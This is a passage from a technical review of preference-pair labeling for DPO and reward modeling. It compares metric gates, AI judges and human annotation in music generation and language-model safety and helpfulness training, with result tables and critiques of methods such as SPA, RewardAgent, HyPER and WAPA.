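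Xu and colleagues ran a separate human evaluation with five annotators per comparison. Generators trained with VisionReward did better than those trained with other scorers or on existing human preference datasets. This doesn't show that automatic labels are better than human ones, because an existing dataset can differ from a new one in its prompts, images and size as well as in who chose the winners.

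Ziv and colleagues didn't allow ties in their music pairs. For each of 20,000 descriptions, a model generated 16 clips, which can form 120 pairs. Programs scored the clips on their match to the description, production quality and musical consistency. The winner's lead had to be larger than 95% of all the differences between clips on one measure, and larger than the median difference on the other two. They chose 30,000 pairs with each measure as the one with the stricter threshold, or 90,000 in total.

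They set a maximum as well as a minimum for the consistency score, because clips of silence or noise tended to score high. A gate with only a minimum would have let those clips through.

They trained two models, the larger of which had about a billion parameters:

| Measure | Smaller model before | After | Larger model before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production quality (higher is better) | 7.08 | 8.10 | 7.13 | 8.26 |
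| Match to the description (higher is better) | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Variation in tempo (lower is better) | 9.09 | 7.57 | 8.01 | 6.11 |
| Statistical distance from reference music (lower is better) | 2.70 | 6.47 | 4.96 | 11.26 |

The match to the description fell slightly, although the winner in every pair had scored higher on that measure. The labels may not have caused the drop. The researchers also added a line to each prompt stating the scores they wanted, and the smaller model's score had already dropped to 0.27 with this line but without DPO. Still, choosing winners that score higher on a measure doesn't guarantee that the finished model will improve on it.

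Listeners preferred the trained models to competing systems, including on how well the music fit the description. Either the automatic measure failed to detect an improvement that people could hear, or better sound led listeners to rate the match higher.

### A separate set of pairs for each criterion

Lei and colleagues generated songs from 20,000 sets of lyrics and built three sets of pairs. They kept their criteria separate instead of requiring one song to win on all of them.

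For the lyrics, a speech recognizer counted the incorrect phonemes (the individual sounds that make up words) in each song, and the song with fewer errors won if the difference was over 40. Because this is a count, not a rate, long songs can exceed that difference more easily than short ones. For the match to the prompt, the winner needed both a minimum score and a lead of 0.1. The minimum was 0.3 for text descriptions and 0.75 for music samples.

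Musicality had no reliable metric, so people ranked songs for 4,000 sets of lyrics. The researchers kept the pairs on which people largely agreed, trained a reward model on them, and used it to label all the generated songs. They then raised the required gap in reward between the two songs in a pair until more than 80% of the labels were correct, which left about 60,000 pairs for training the song generator. If exactly 80% were correct, about 12,000 of those pairs would have the wrong winner.

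Lei and colleagues trained one copy of the generator on each set, then blended the three copies by averaging their parameters. For comparison, they also trained a single copy on all the pairs mixed together:

| Training pairs | Phoneme errors | Match to text description | Predicted enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 0.31 | 7.70 |
| Lyrics | 6.5% | 0.30 | 7.72 |
| Prompt match | 10.3% | 0.34 | 7.75 |
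| Musicality | 11.2% | 0.32 | 7.78 |
| All three, mixed | 7.5% | 0.33 | 7.76 |
| All three, blended afterwards | 7.2% | 0.34 | 7.78 |

(For the lyrics pairs, the paper's text gives an error rate of 7.0% instead of 6.5%.)

Each set of pairs helped most with its own criterion. The musicality pairs, which are the closest to human labels, led to the highest predicted enjoyment but slightly more errors in the lyrics. Pairs chosen by taste alone may therefore worsen a measurable fault, which is a reason to combine them with pairs chosen by a metric.

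A metric-first pipeline does this by putting both kinds in one file, much like the mixed training here. The researchers conclude that blending works better, but its advantage is tiny, and the test used only 20 sets of lyrics with up to three songs each. A more practical benefit of blending is that a developer can change the weight of each copy afterwards to favor, say, clearer lyrics, without collecting new labels or training again.

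Ten music professionals rated the blended model at 3.42 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.18 for the model without DPO, each with a margin of about 0.05. They also rated it higher for melody and for following the lyrics. This is a clearer gain than the one in DeepMesh's user study. But the professionals didn't rate the copies trained on only one set of labels, so it's unclear whether the automatic labels or the ones derived from human rankings did more to raise the ratings.

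### Does training on one metric damage the others?

Wang and colleagues tested this directly on MusicGen-small, a music generator with 300 million parameters. It made six clips for each description, and a scorer ranked them. The researchers paired each of the top two clips with each of the bottom two and trained the model with DPO. They repeated this with three metrics, one at a time:

| Metric that chose the winners | Match to description | Song aesthetics | Audio quality |
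|---|---|---|---|
| Match to description | Rose | – | Fell |
| Song aesthetics | – | Rose | Fell |
| Audio quality | Fell | Fell | Rose |

The dashes mark results that the researchers don't single out in their summary. Using any one metric raised the score on that metric but lowered the score on at least one other. N-DPO in the Mesh-RFT study had the same problem.

They then replaced the metrics with AI models that graded the audio of each clip on seven qualities, including fit to the description, rhythm and production. Labels from each of three models improved all three metrics at once, although by less than the largest gain from a single metric. The metrics played no part in choosing these winners, so this is a fairly independent test.

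The AI judge's grade is a weighted average in which fit to the description counts for only 25%, so excellent production can make up for ignoring part of the request.

Wang and colleagues also tried requests with a measurable answer, such as a particular tempo, key or instrument, on ACE-Step, a larger generator. Here they used reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. Rewards from specialized audio-analysis programs reliably improved all three attributes. Rewards from an AI judge helped somewhat with tempo and instruments, but not at all with key. The audio-analysis programs also measured the results, which gave the rewards based on them an advantage. Even so, the judge's failure on key suggests that if a customer orders a song in D minor, a key detector is a better first check than a general judge of music. The judge can then help choose among the songs that pass.

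## What does the evidence from language-model training show?

A developer training a language model can put one criterion ahead of another when labeling pairs, when combining rewards, or when deciding which pairs people should label. A metric-first gate determines the winner of some pairs and which other pairs people judge. Each project below does only part of this, and most use scores from AI models, whereas DeepMesh used a geometric distance.

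### Labeling harmlessness before helpfulness

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do about thoughts of self-harm. A careless answer could be dangerous, but a bare refusal could leave the person feeling dismissed. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, train models to put harmlessness first and helpfulness second. In their method, Self-Priority Alignment, the model being trained does all the labeling:

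1. It writes three or five answers to a prompt.
2. It scores each answer from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and for helpfulness.
3. It reads the answers and their scores, writes an improved answer, and scores that too.
4. Two filters remove prompts on which the scores look unreliable.
5. In each remaining pair, the more harmless answer wins. If the two tie, the more helpful one wins.

A pair counts only if the two scores also differ by a minimum total, such as 3 points. For questions that test honesty, honesty replaces harmlessness.

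Huang and colleagues define their goal in terms of a safety threshold, but SPA's labeling rule doesn't use one. An answer with a harmlessness score of 10 beats one with a 9, however unhelpful it is, and a 4 beats a 3 even if both answers are dangerous. A gate with a threshold of 8 would send the first pair to a person and discard the second. Helpfulness still decides some pairs in SPA because harmlessness scores are whole numbers and often tie.

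#### The two filters

The consistency filter keeps a prompt only if the improved answer scores higher than every original answer on both criteria. If it doesn't, Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can't reliably judge its own answers to that prompt. As a side effect, the filter drops any prompt with an original answer that scored 10 for harmlessness, since no answer can score higher.

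In the prompts that remain, the improved answer beats each original on both criteria, so it would win under any sensible rule. Which criterion comes first matters only when two original answers are compared. Such pairs are half of all possible pairs when the model writes three originals, and two thirds when it writes five.

The variance filter uses the determinant of the scores' covariance matrix:

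(variance of harmlessness) × (variance of helpfulness) − (covariance)²

The filter drops a prompt if this number is zero or above a set limit. Huang and colleagues chose an upper limit because a small model, Mistral 7B, agreed much less with GPT-4o when prompts with widely varying scores were included. The number is zero when, for example, all the sampled answers tie on harmlessness, so the filter removes some of the prompts on which helpfulness should decide.

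#### A loss that can cancel the priority

SPA trains on the pairs with a variant of SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, so that long answers have no built-in advantage, and asks the winner to lead by a set margin. SPA also gives each pair a weight:

weight = (difference in total score / average difference in the batch)^α

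The total score is harmlessness plus helpfulness, and α is a positive number that the developer chooses. Suppose the winner scores 9 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, while the loser scores 6 and 7. Both totals are 13, so the weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair, even though harmlessness overrode helpfulness here, as the labels are supposed to teach.

The paper includes a proof that one score can express the strict order if harmlessness has a large enough weight, much like the bonus M for passing a gate. But the part of the proof about training assumes a squared-error loss, while SPA uses a weighted SimPO loss.

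#### Results

Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 300 prompts from each of two collections of risky requests, SafeRLHF and WildGuard, and on 400 from HoneSet, which tests honesty. GPT-4o then scored the answers to 500 test prompts from each collection:

| Test | Harmlessness or honesty, before | After | Helpfulness, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 9.62 | 9.90 | 5.23 | 7.14 |
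| WildGuard | 8.22 | 8.85 | 6.09 | 6.22 |
| HoneSet | 6.30 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 7.83 |

Both scores rose on all three tests. Four students checked a sample of GPT-4o's choices between answers and agreed with 76% to 94% of them, depending on the test. But the gains don't always transfer. The model trained on SafeRLHF became more harmless on WildGuard (from 8.22 to 9.29) but less helpful (from 6.11 to 5.26).

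The most relevant baseline uses the same kind of self-scoring but labels pairs by a weighted sum. The paper calls it Reward Soups, after a method that merges separately trained models, though its appendix describes weighted labels. These are the SafeRLHF results:

| Labels | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 6:4 | 9.87 | 6.14 |
| Weighted sum, 7:3 | 9.80 | 5.94 |
| Weighted sum, 8:2 | 9.30 | 6.85 |
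| Weighted sum, 9:1 | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| SPA, harmlessness first | 9.90 | 7.14 |

This is weak evidence for a strict order, because the 9:1 sum already ranks answers in almost exactly the same order as SPA. On a scale from 1 to 10, helpfulness can differ by at most 9 points, and a one-point lead in harmlessness also adds 9 points to the weighted sum. The two rules can therefore disagree only when the sum produces an exact tie, so the strict order can't explain the difference of almost a full point in helpfulness. More likely causes are SPA's improved answers, its filters, or chance. Chance may have a large effect, since the 8:2 sum produced a less harmless model than the 6:4 sum despite giving harmlessness more weight.

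The choice of loss also makes a large difference. On SafeRLHF, SPA scored 5.80 for helpfulness with ordinary DPO, 6.98 with SimPO and 7.14 with the weighted version. Removing the filters lowered both harmlessness and helpfulness by more than 0.1 points.

### Switching between two rewards

An early way to give safety priority was to choose between two reward models during reinforcement learning. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes a chatbot trained with one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, both of which learned from human comparisons. Each gave an answer a score between 0 and 1, and this rule combined them:

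- If Meta had tagged the prompt as risky, or the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

Meta then rescaled the result and subtracted the usual KL penalty.

At the 0.15 threshold on Meta's test set, 89% of the answers the safety model flagged were unsafe (its precision), but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe answers (its recall). On an untagged prompt, the unsafe answers it missed would receive their full helpfulness score. Tagging risky prompts reduced this problem, because every answer to a tagged prompt got its safety score instead.

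The rule can rank an unsafe answer above a safe one, even though it resembles a gate. Suppose an untagged prompt has an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 and a safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05. The unsafe answer gets the higher reward. Adding a fixed bonus M for passing, as in M × pass + h, would prevent this.

On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't affect the reward. If a refusal scores 0.95 for safety and a careful, useful answer scores 0.90, the refusal gets the higher reward. If safety were a gate instead, both would pass and the reward would depend on helpfulness.

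The safety model was also much better at judging clear cases. It matched people's choices on 94.3% of the safety comparisons in which they called one answer significantly better, but on only 55.3% of those in which they saw a negligible difference or weren't sure. The results in *Llama 2* are for the whole training process, so they don't show how much this rule contributed.

### Adding checks to a preference score

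Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, add the results of automatic checks to a preference score instead of switching between them. Their system, RewardAgent, computes:

reward = λ × preference score + sum of (weight × check score)

They set λ and all the other weights to 1. The preference score comes from ArmoRM, an existing reward model. A language model reads the request and decides which of two checks to run, if any:

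- The factuality check finds the main factual disagreement between two answers, gathers evidence about it, and scores each answer. The evidence can come from a search engine or from the language model's own knowledge.
- The instruction check lists the requirements that a program can test, such as a word limit, and writes and runs a short program for each one. Its score is the share of requirements that the answer meets.

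#### What a sum permits

Suppose a request asks for fewer than 100 words and no commas. Answer A breaks the word limit but reads well, so it gets a check score of 0.5 and a preference score of 0.9. Answer B meets both requirements but reads poorly, so it gets 1 and 0.3. If the two scores are added, A wins by 1.4 to 1.3. A gate that requires answers to meet both requirements would label B the winner without considering style.

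A larger weight on the check would reverse the result, but the weight needed depends on the request. If preference scores span one point and a request has five requirements, an answer that misses one loses a fifth of the check's weight. The weight must exceed 5 to guarantee that an answer meeting all five outscores one that misses any.

The sum has an advantage when the check is wrong. If the program miscounts the words and rejects a good answer, a high preference score can still outweigh the mistake. The sum can also rank two answers that both break a rule, whereas a metric-first pipeline would discard the pair.

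#### Results

RewardAgent, with GPT-4o mini running its checks, chose the better answer an average of 72.5% of the time across three benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone. The checks themselves account for much of this gain. Replacing the factuality check with a single score from GPT-4o mini reduced accuracy on RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks, from 73.1% to 54.0%.

Peng and colleagues built another of the benchmarks, IFBench, from 444 pairs in which one answer meets every requirement and the other misses at least one. A perfect gate would get every pair right. RewardAgent got 75.5% right, or 77.5% when the researchers specified which check to run. The remaining errors could come from faulty checking programs, from requirements about style that no program can test, or from a high preference score outweighing a correct check. Replacing the sum with a gate and rerunning the benchmark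 would help separate these causes, but the paper doesn't include that test.

Peng and colleagues also trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with DPO. The model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair. No person labeled these pairs. For this test, RewardAgent used small open models instead of GPT-4o mini.

| Test | Before DPO | Labels from ArmoRM | Labels from RewardAgent |
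|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| CELLO (complex instructions) | 51.5 | 58.1 | 65.7 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Training on preference scores alone made the model worse at factual questions, and adding the checks avoided that without lowering the conversation score. The advantage was less consistent on a dataset of answers from other models, where RewardAgent's labels led to slightly lower scores than ArmoRM's on TruthfulQA, CELLO and MT-Bench.

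A developer with many checks to choose from also has to decide which to trust. Li, Chen and colleagues found in *ENCORE* that safety rules with more widely spread ratings tend to be less accurate at identifying the answer people prefer. A wide spread could therefore be a warning sign before a developer uses a rule to filter answers, but it doesn't prove the rule is bad, because a safety check may be right to reject an answer that people like.

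### Choosing which pairs people label

Researchers at Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, tried to predict where human labels would help most. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes their method, HyPER, which divides pairs between people and a language model. HyPER needs some pairs that both have labeled, so the team first built MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs labeled by both crowdworkers and GPT-4.

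They then made many mixtures of the two kinds of labels and trained a reward model on each. They fit a regression to predict each model's RewardBench score from the kinds of pairs that people had labeled, such as those with long prompts or similar answers. This let them compare new mixtures without training a reward model on each, and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels beat the fully human-labeled data. For 10,000 pairs at $5 a label, that would cut the cost from $50,000 to $18,500. This excludes the cost of the doubly labeled pairs needed to train the regression, although a developer could reuse the regression on later datasets.

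Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple pairs may not need a person, while very complex ones may be just as hard for people as for the model. A gate, however, sends people every pair in which both outputs pass, including those too easy or too hard for their judgment to add much.

#### Human labels as examples for AI judges

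In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels to guide AI judges. They gathered 40 million existing preference pairs and kept 26 million after checking and correcting the labels.

The first stage had eight rounds. In each, people labeled some pairs, and the researchers tested the current reward model against those labels. They retrieved up to eight similar unlabeled pairs for each pair the model got wrong, and fewer for each pair it got right, depending on its confidence. For example, they retrieved four if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 60%, and one if it gave 95%. AI judges then labeled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs as examples in their prompts.

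People did no labeling in the second stage. Existing labels could stay if they matched the first-stage reward models' predictions, and AI judges decided disputed pairs with the help of human-labeled examples.

Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through human verification. The number may be much lower, since fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which is roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels. Even so, in a test of one round, human curation raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering the data with AI judges alone raised it by 0.1. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs produced almost no gain.

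How people worked also made a large difference. In a separate test, the starting reward model scored 71.0:

| What annotators had | Score after adding their labels |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

For pairs with fairly objective answers, a language model could first judge whether each answer was correct. The annotator saw this judgment but still read the answers and made the decision. The automatic check came before the person, as in a metric-first pipeline, but it didn't limit which pairs the person saw or choose any winners. The annotator could therefore correct the check's mistakes, but a person had to judge every pair.

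Liu and colleagues also compared several ways of labeling with the verified human labels:

| Method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

People outperformed unaided AI judges by 13 points on subjective pairs but only 6 points on objective ones. This supports saving human time for matters of taste. But the verified labels came from people who had used AI tools, which probably favors methods that combine people and AI.

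Their results also show that, among existing reward models, raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to more than 90 didn't consistently improve performance on newer benchmarks. HyPER's mixtures were chosen to score well on RewardBench, so its savings may not carry over fully to other tests.

#### Who benefits from the human labels?

A method that improves labels on average may still represent some people's preferences poorly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied how to divide a limited number of human labels among people with different tastes. They used datasets of invented people, each with a written profile and known preferences. A small language model predicted every choice, and the researchers could replace 20% of its predictions with the true labels without collecting new human labels.

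Their method, WAPA, estimates the error in each prediction as:

μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

Here p is the small model's probability that the person prefers the first answer, and μ is the average probability from three larger models. The estimated error is 0.09 if both are 0.9, 0.25 if both are 0.5, and 0.65 if p is 0.9 but μ is 0.2. The method therefore prioritizes confident predictions that are probably wrong over uncertain ones.

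WAPA can also give extra weight to people whose preferences the labels represent badly, or to a group that the developer chooses. The table shows label accuracy for one dataset, measured as 100% minus the average squared error:

| How the 20% were chosen | Everyone | Worst-served 10% | Chosen group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true labels | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| At random | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
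| WAPA, equal weights | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| WAPA, extra weight for both groups | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

The chosen group gained 4 points from its extra weight, with little loss for everyone else. The worst-served people didn't gain, even though this setting also favored them, because the chosen group competed with them for labels.

These differences nearly disappeared after training. Ding and colleagues trained the small model with DPO on the mixed labels and tested how well it predicted new choices. On two datasets, four different settings for whom to favor changed each measure by at most 0.13 percentage points. Choosing labels with WAPA, which looks for the predictions most likely to be wrong, had a larger effect, improving the results by at least 0.37 points over choosing at random.

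Thirteen people also ranked answers by how well they suited the profiles, without knowing which model had written each one. On average, they ranked the model with 20% true labels about as high as one trained entirely on true labels, although they ranked the latter first more often (37.9% against 27.3%).

### Routing compared with a fixed gate

A gate sends people the pairs in which both outputs pass, whereas a router such as HyPER or WAPA sends them the pairs on which their judgment should improve the labels most. These can be quite different pairs. For example, a gate may send people two passing programs that differ so clearly that an AI judge could pick the better one, but not show them a pair in which a weak test chose the wrong winner.

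The invented example below divides 470 pairs into four groups. The automatic label comes from the gate when only one output passes and from an AI judge when both pass.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Wrong automatic labels | Wrong human labels | Errors avoided by asking people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass, clear difference | 200 | 8% | 5% | 6 |
| Both pass, subtle difference | 130 | 40% | 25% | 19.5 |
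| One passes a reliable test | 100 | 1% | 10% | −9 |
| One passes a weak test | 40 | 30% | 10% | 8 |

The gate sends the first two groups to people, which takes 330 labels and avoids 25.5 errors. A router that can distinguish the groups sends the second and fourth to people, which takes 170 labels and avoids 27.5 errors. It also does not send people the third group, where they would add errors.

The router's advantage depends on distinguishing the groups. If it can't and picks 170 pairs at random, it avoids only about 9 errors. The gate is easier to start with and to explain because it needs no such predictions and no pairs labeled by both people and a model.

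Routing also doesn't guarantee that one criterion takes priority over another. An AI judge that labels the pairs not sent to people may prefer a tidy program that crashes to a messy one that works. A developer can avoid this by keeping the gate's decisions and, when both outputs pass, using a router to choose whether a person or an AI judge labels the pair. The router could also pick out suspicious pairs that the metric decided and send them to a person to check.

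An audit of metric-decided pairs can help a developer decide whether to use a router that sends some of them to people. If the metric makes fewer mistakes than people do and its mistakes have no obvious pattern, a router would help little on those pairs. If the mistakes are concentrated in recognizable cases, such as programs with few tests, sending those pairs to people should help. When both outputs pass, the developer would need to know whether people are more reliable than an AI judge, and on which prompts.

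Researchers could compare the two approaches directly by taking one pool of pairs and collecting the same number of human labels on pairs chosen by a gate, by a router, and at random. They would then train a model on each set, measure how often its outputs pass new tests, and ask people to compare the outputs that pass. Counting label errors alone wouldn't be enough, since in Ding and colleagues' study a 4-point gain in one group's label accuracy made almost no difference to the trained model.
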